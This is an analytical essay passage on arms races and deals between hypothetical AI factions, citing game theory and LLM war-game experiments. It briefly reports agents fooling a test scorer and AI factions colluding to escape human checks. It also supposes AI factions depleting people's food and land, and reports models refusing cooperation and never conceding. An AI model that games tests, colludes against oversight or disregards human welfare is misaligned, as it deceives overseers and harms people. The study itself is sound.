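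A faction made up of many agents could still waste money for internal reasons, as the Soviet leadership did when its arms makers used SDI to win approval for old projects. If the faction rewarded its weapons designers for getting projects approved, they might learn to exaggerate the threat from a rival, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to fool a test's scorer.

Human rivalries also escalate out of pride or anger, which may matter less between machines. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports an experiment in which people held back when researchers described their opponent as an optimizing machine. The players were human, so the experiment does not show how one AI system would treat another.

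### Deals between systems that can read each other's code

AI systems may have ways to build trust that governments lack, because one program can read another. For example, each faction could let a short program decide whether to arm. The program reads the other faction's program and arms only if the two differ. If both factions use this program, both stay disarmed. If one faction secretly changed its program, the other would arm, so the first would gain nothing.

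*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this idea to a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz and notes that it works only if the programs match exactly. Even a stray comma in one of them would lead to an arms race. Later versions disarm whenever they can prove that the other program will do the same, even if it is written differently. They are less fragile, but a rival might still exploit them, and other work has found unstable outcomes even when each program can read the other completely.

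Researchers cannot yet tell what a large AI model will do in a crisis from the billions of numbers that make it up. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) therefore extends the theory to cases in which each side sees only part of the other.

Reading a rival's code may also reveal how to attack it, which is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on competition between states to build superintelligent AI, cites work by Vaynman and Volpe on when the trade-off is worst. Inspectors need to see more when military technology is hard to tell from civilian technology, and what they see is more sensitive when the two are closely integrated. Both conditions would hold for AI factions, since the same processors could run a mine or guide missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about agreements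 between states, arguing that inspection arrangements can work without being ideal.

A faction might also make binding commitments, for example by building a system that it cannot later alter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that this ability can either prevent conflict or cause it. If a leader binds itself to build two weapons for every one its rival builds, and the rival can verify this, the rival has little reason to start, so the commitment would discourage an arms race rather than exhaust the rival. But if both sides rush to bind themselves first, which the paper calls a "commitment race", they may end up with incompatible commitments and no way to back down.

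Experiments with language models suggest that communication helps even when promises are not binding. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), four models played 320 games in which each player could either attack or do nothing. The best result was to attack a player who did nothing, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing while someone else attacked. In all but one version, the players did not know how long a game would last.

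| Version of the game | Share of games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know that the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |

Most of the wars between two players began in the first round. When players could send messages, the remaining wars were more often attacks by one side on a peaceful opponent, so some models had probably trusted an opponent that planned to attack. War was more common with three players, which is a bad sign for a world with several AI factions. War was universal when players knew when the game would end, which fits the theory that nobody keeps a promise in the last round. But players in these games could not buy arms or inspect one another, and Chupilkin cautions that the models' choices reflect their training data and instructions.

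Jensen and colleagues found less willingness to make deals. Asked whether a country should cooperate with a nuclear arms control agreement, the Chinese model GLM refused 72 percent of the time and Gemini 69 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 56 percent of the time. These questions allowed only yes or no. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. The high refusal rates may therefore partly reflect the lack of a way to bargain.

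Factions might go further than a treaty and merge by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals and handing it everything they own. In Hirshleifer's model, with resources of 2 and 1 and an *m* of 1, each side can expect 0.75 units from an arms race. A merged faction would have all 3 units to use. Any mixture that gave each side's goals more than a quarter of the weight would be better for both than competing.

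But each side would have to check that the successor had the agreed goals, and would be tempted to tilt it towards its own. A faction that gave up its resources first would also be left defenceless. If their goals did not conflict much, the factions might not need to merge. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes an auction experiment in which language models with different objectives settled into separate niches, and did so more strongly when they had more resources.

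A deal between AI factions could be worse for people than a stalemate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* treats cooperation between AI agents as a danger when their objectives conflict with human preferences, partly because people may want some AI systems to keep others in check. Two merged factions would have no reason to compete for human support.

### Exhaustion without a public

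The Soviet Union ended through the political decisions of leaders and republics that no longer wanted to maintain it. An AI faction under the same strain would have no voters or shoppers to lose patience, though it might split if its copies developed different goals. Otherwise, exhaustion would have to mean physical decline. A faction that spent so much on arms that it stopped replacing some of its machines would shrink. If it normally replaced a tenth of them each year but now replaced only half that many, it would lose about half its capacity in 14 years. A rival whose output doubled every year or two would overwhelm it long before then.

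A declining faction could instead give in, but today's language models show little sign of doing so in games. In Payne's 21 crises, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when losing badly. After a move at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. If an AI faction behaved this way, threats alone would be unlikely to persuade it to quit, and it might keep arming until it lost a war.

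People living among such factions would face shortages before the factions did. A faction depends on keeping people fed and housed only while they do its work. Once machines do that work, a faction that doesn't value people for their own sake can treat the food, electricity and land they use as spare resources, and use them up before it cuts the upkeep of its own machines.

Even without an arms race, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while total output grew, as Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If people's share of spending became very small, businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to ordinary market competition, with no faction intending harm. Military rivalry would add to the pressure. *AI Researchers Must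 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could come to put their AI systems ahead of human welfare, and suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

Binder makes a similar point about governments that no longer need their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. But he also argues that the same machines could build houses and hospitals, and that everyone could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, though he sees political obstacles to this.

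How far a faction would fall behind by looking after people depends on when the rivalry starts. Suppose a faction produces 100 units a year, each unit it reinvests adds another unit of yearly output, and supporting the people in its territory takes 50 units every year. After five years it produces 1,650 units a year, while a rival that supports nobody produces 3,200, so the faction is about a year behind. If a small lead is fairly decisive, with an *m* of 2, that delay is enough to force the faction into total mobilization, and it would be under great pressure to abandon its people. If the rivalry starts when both factions already produce 1,000 units a year, the same support sets the faction back by less than a month.

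Land may not become easy to spare. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, and an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would need a lot of land for solar panels. Growth would make tractors and fertilizer cheaper, but it would also make fields more valuable to anyone who needed electricity more than food. A faction that could easily feed people in its first years might find it harder to leave them their farms after the economy had doubled a few more times.
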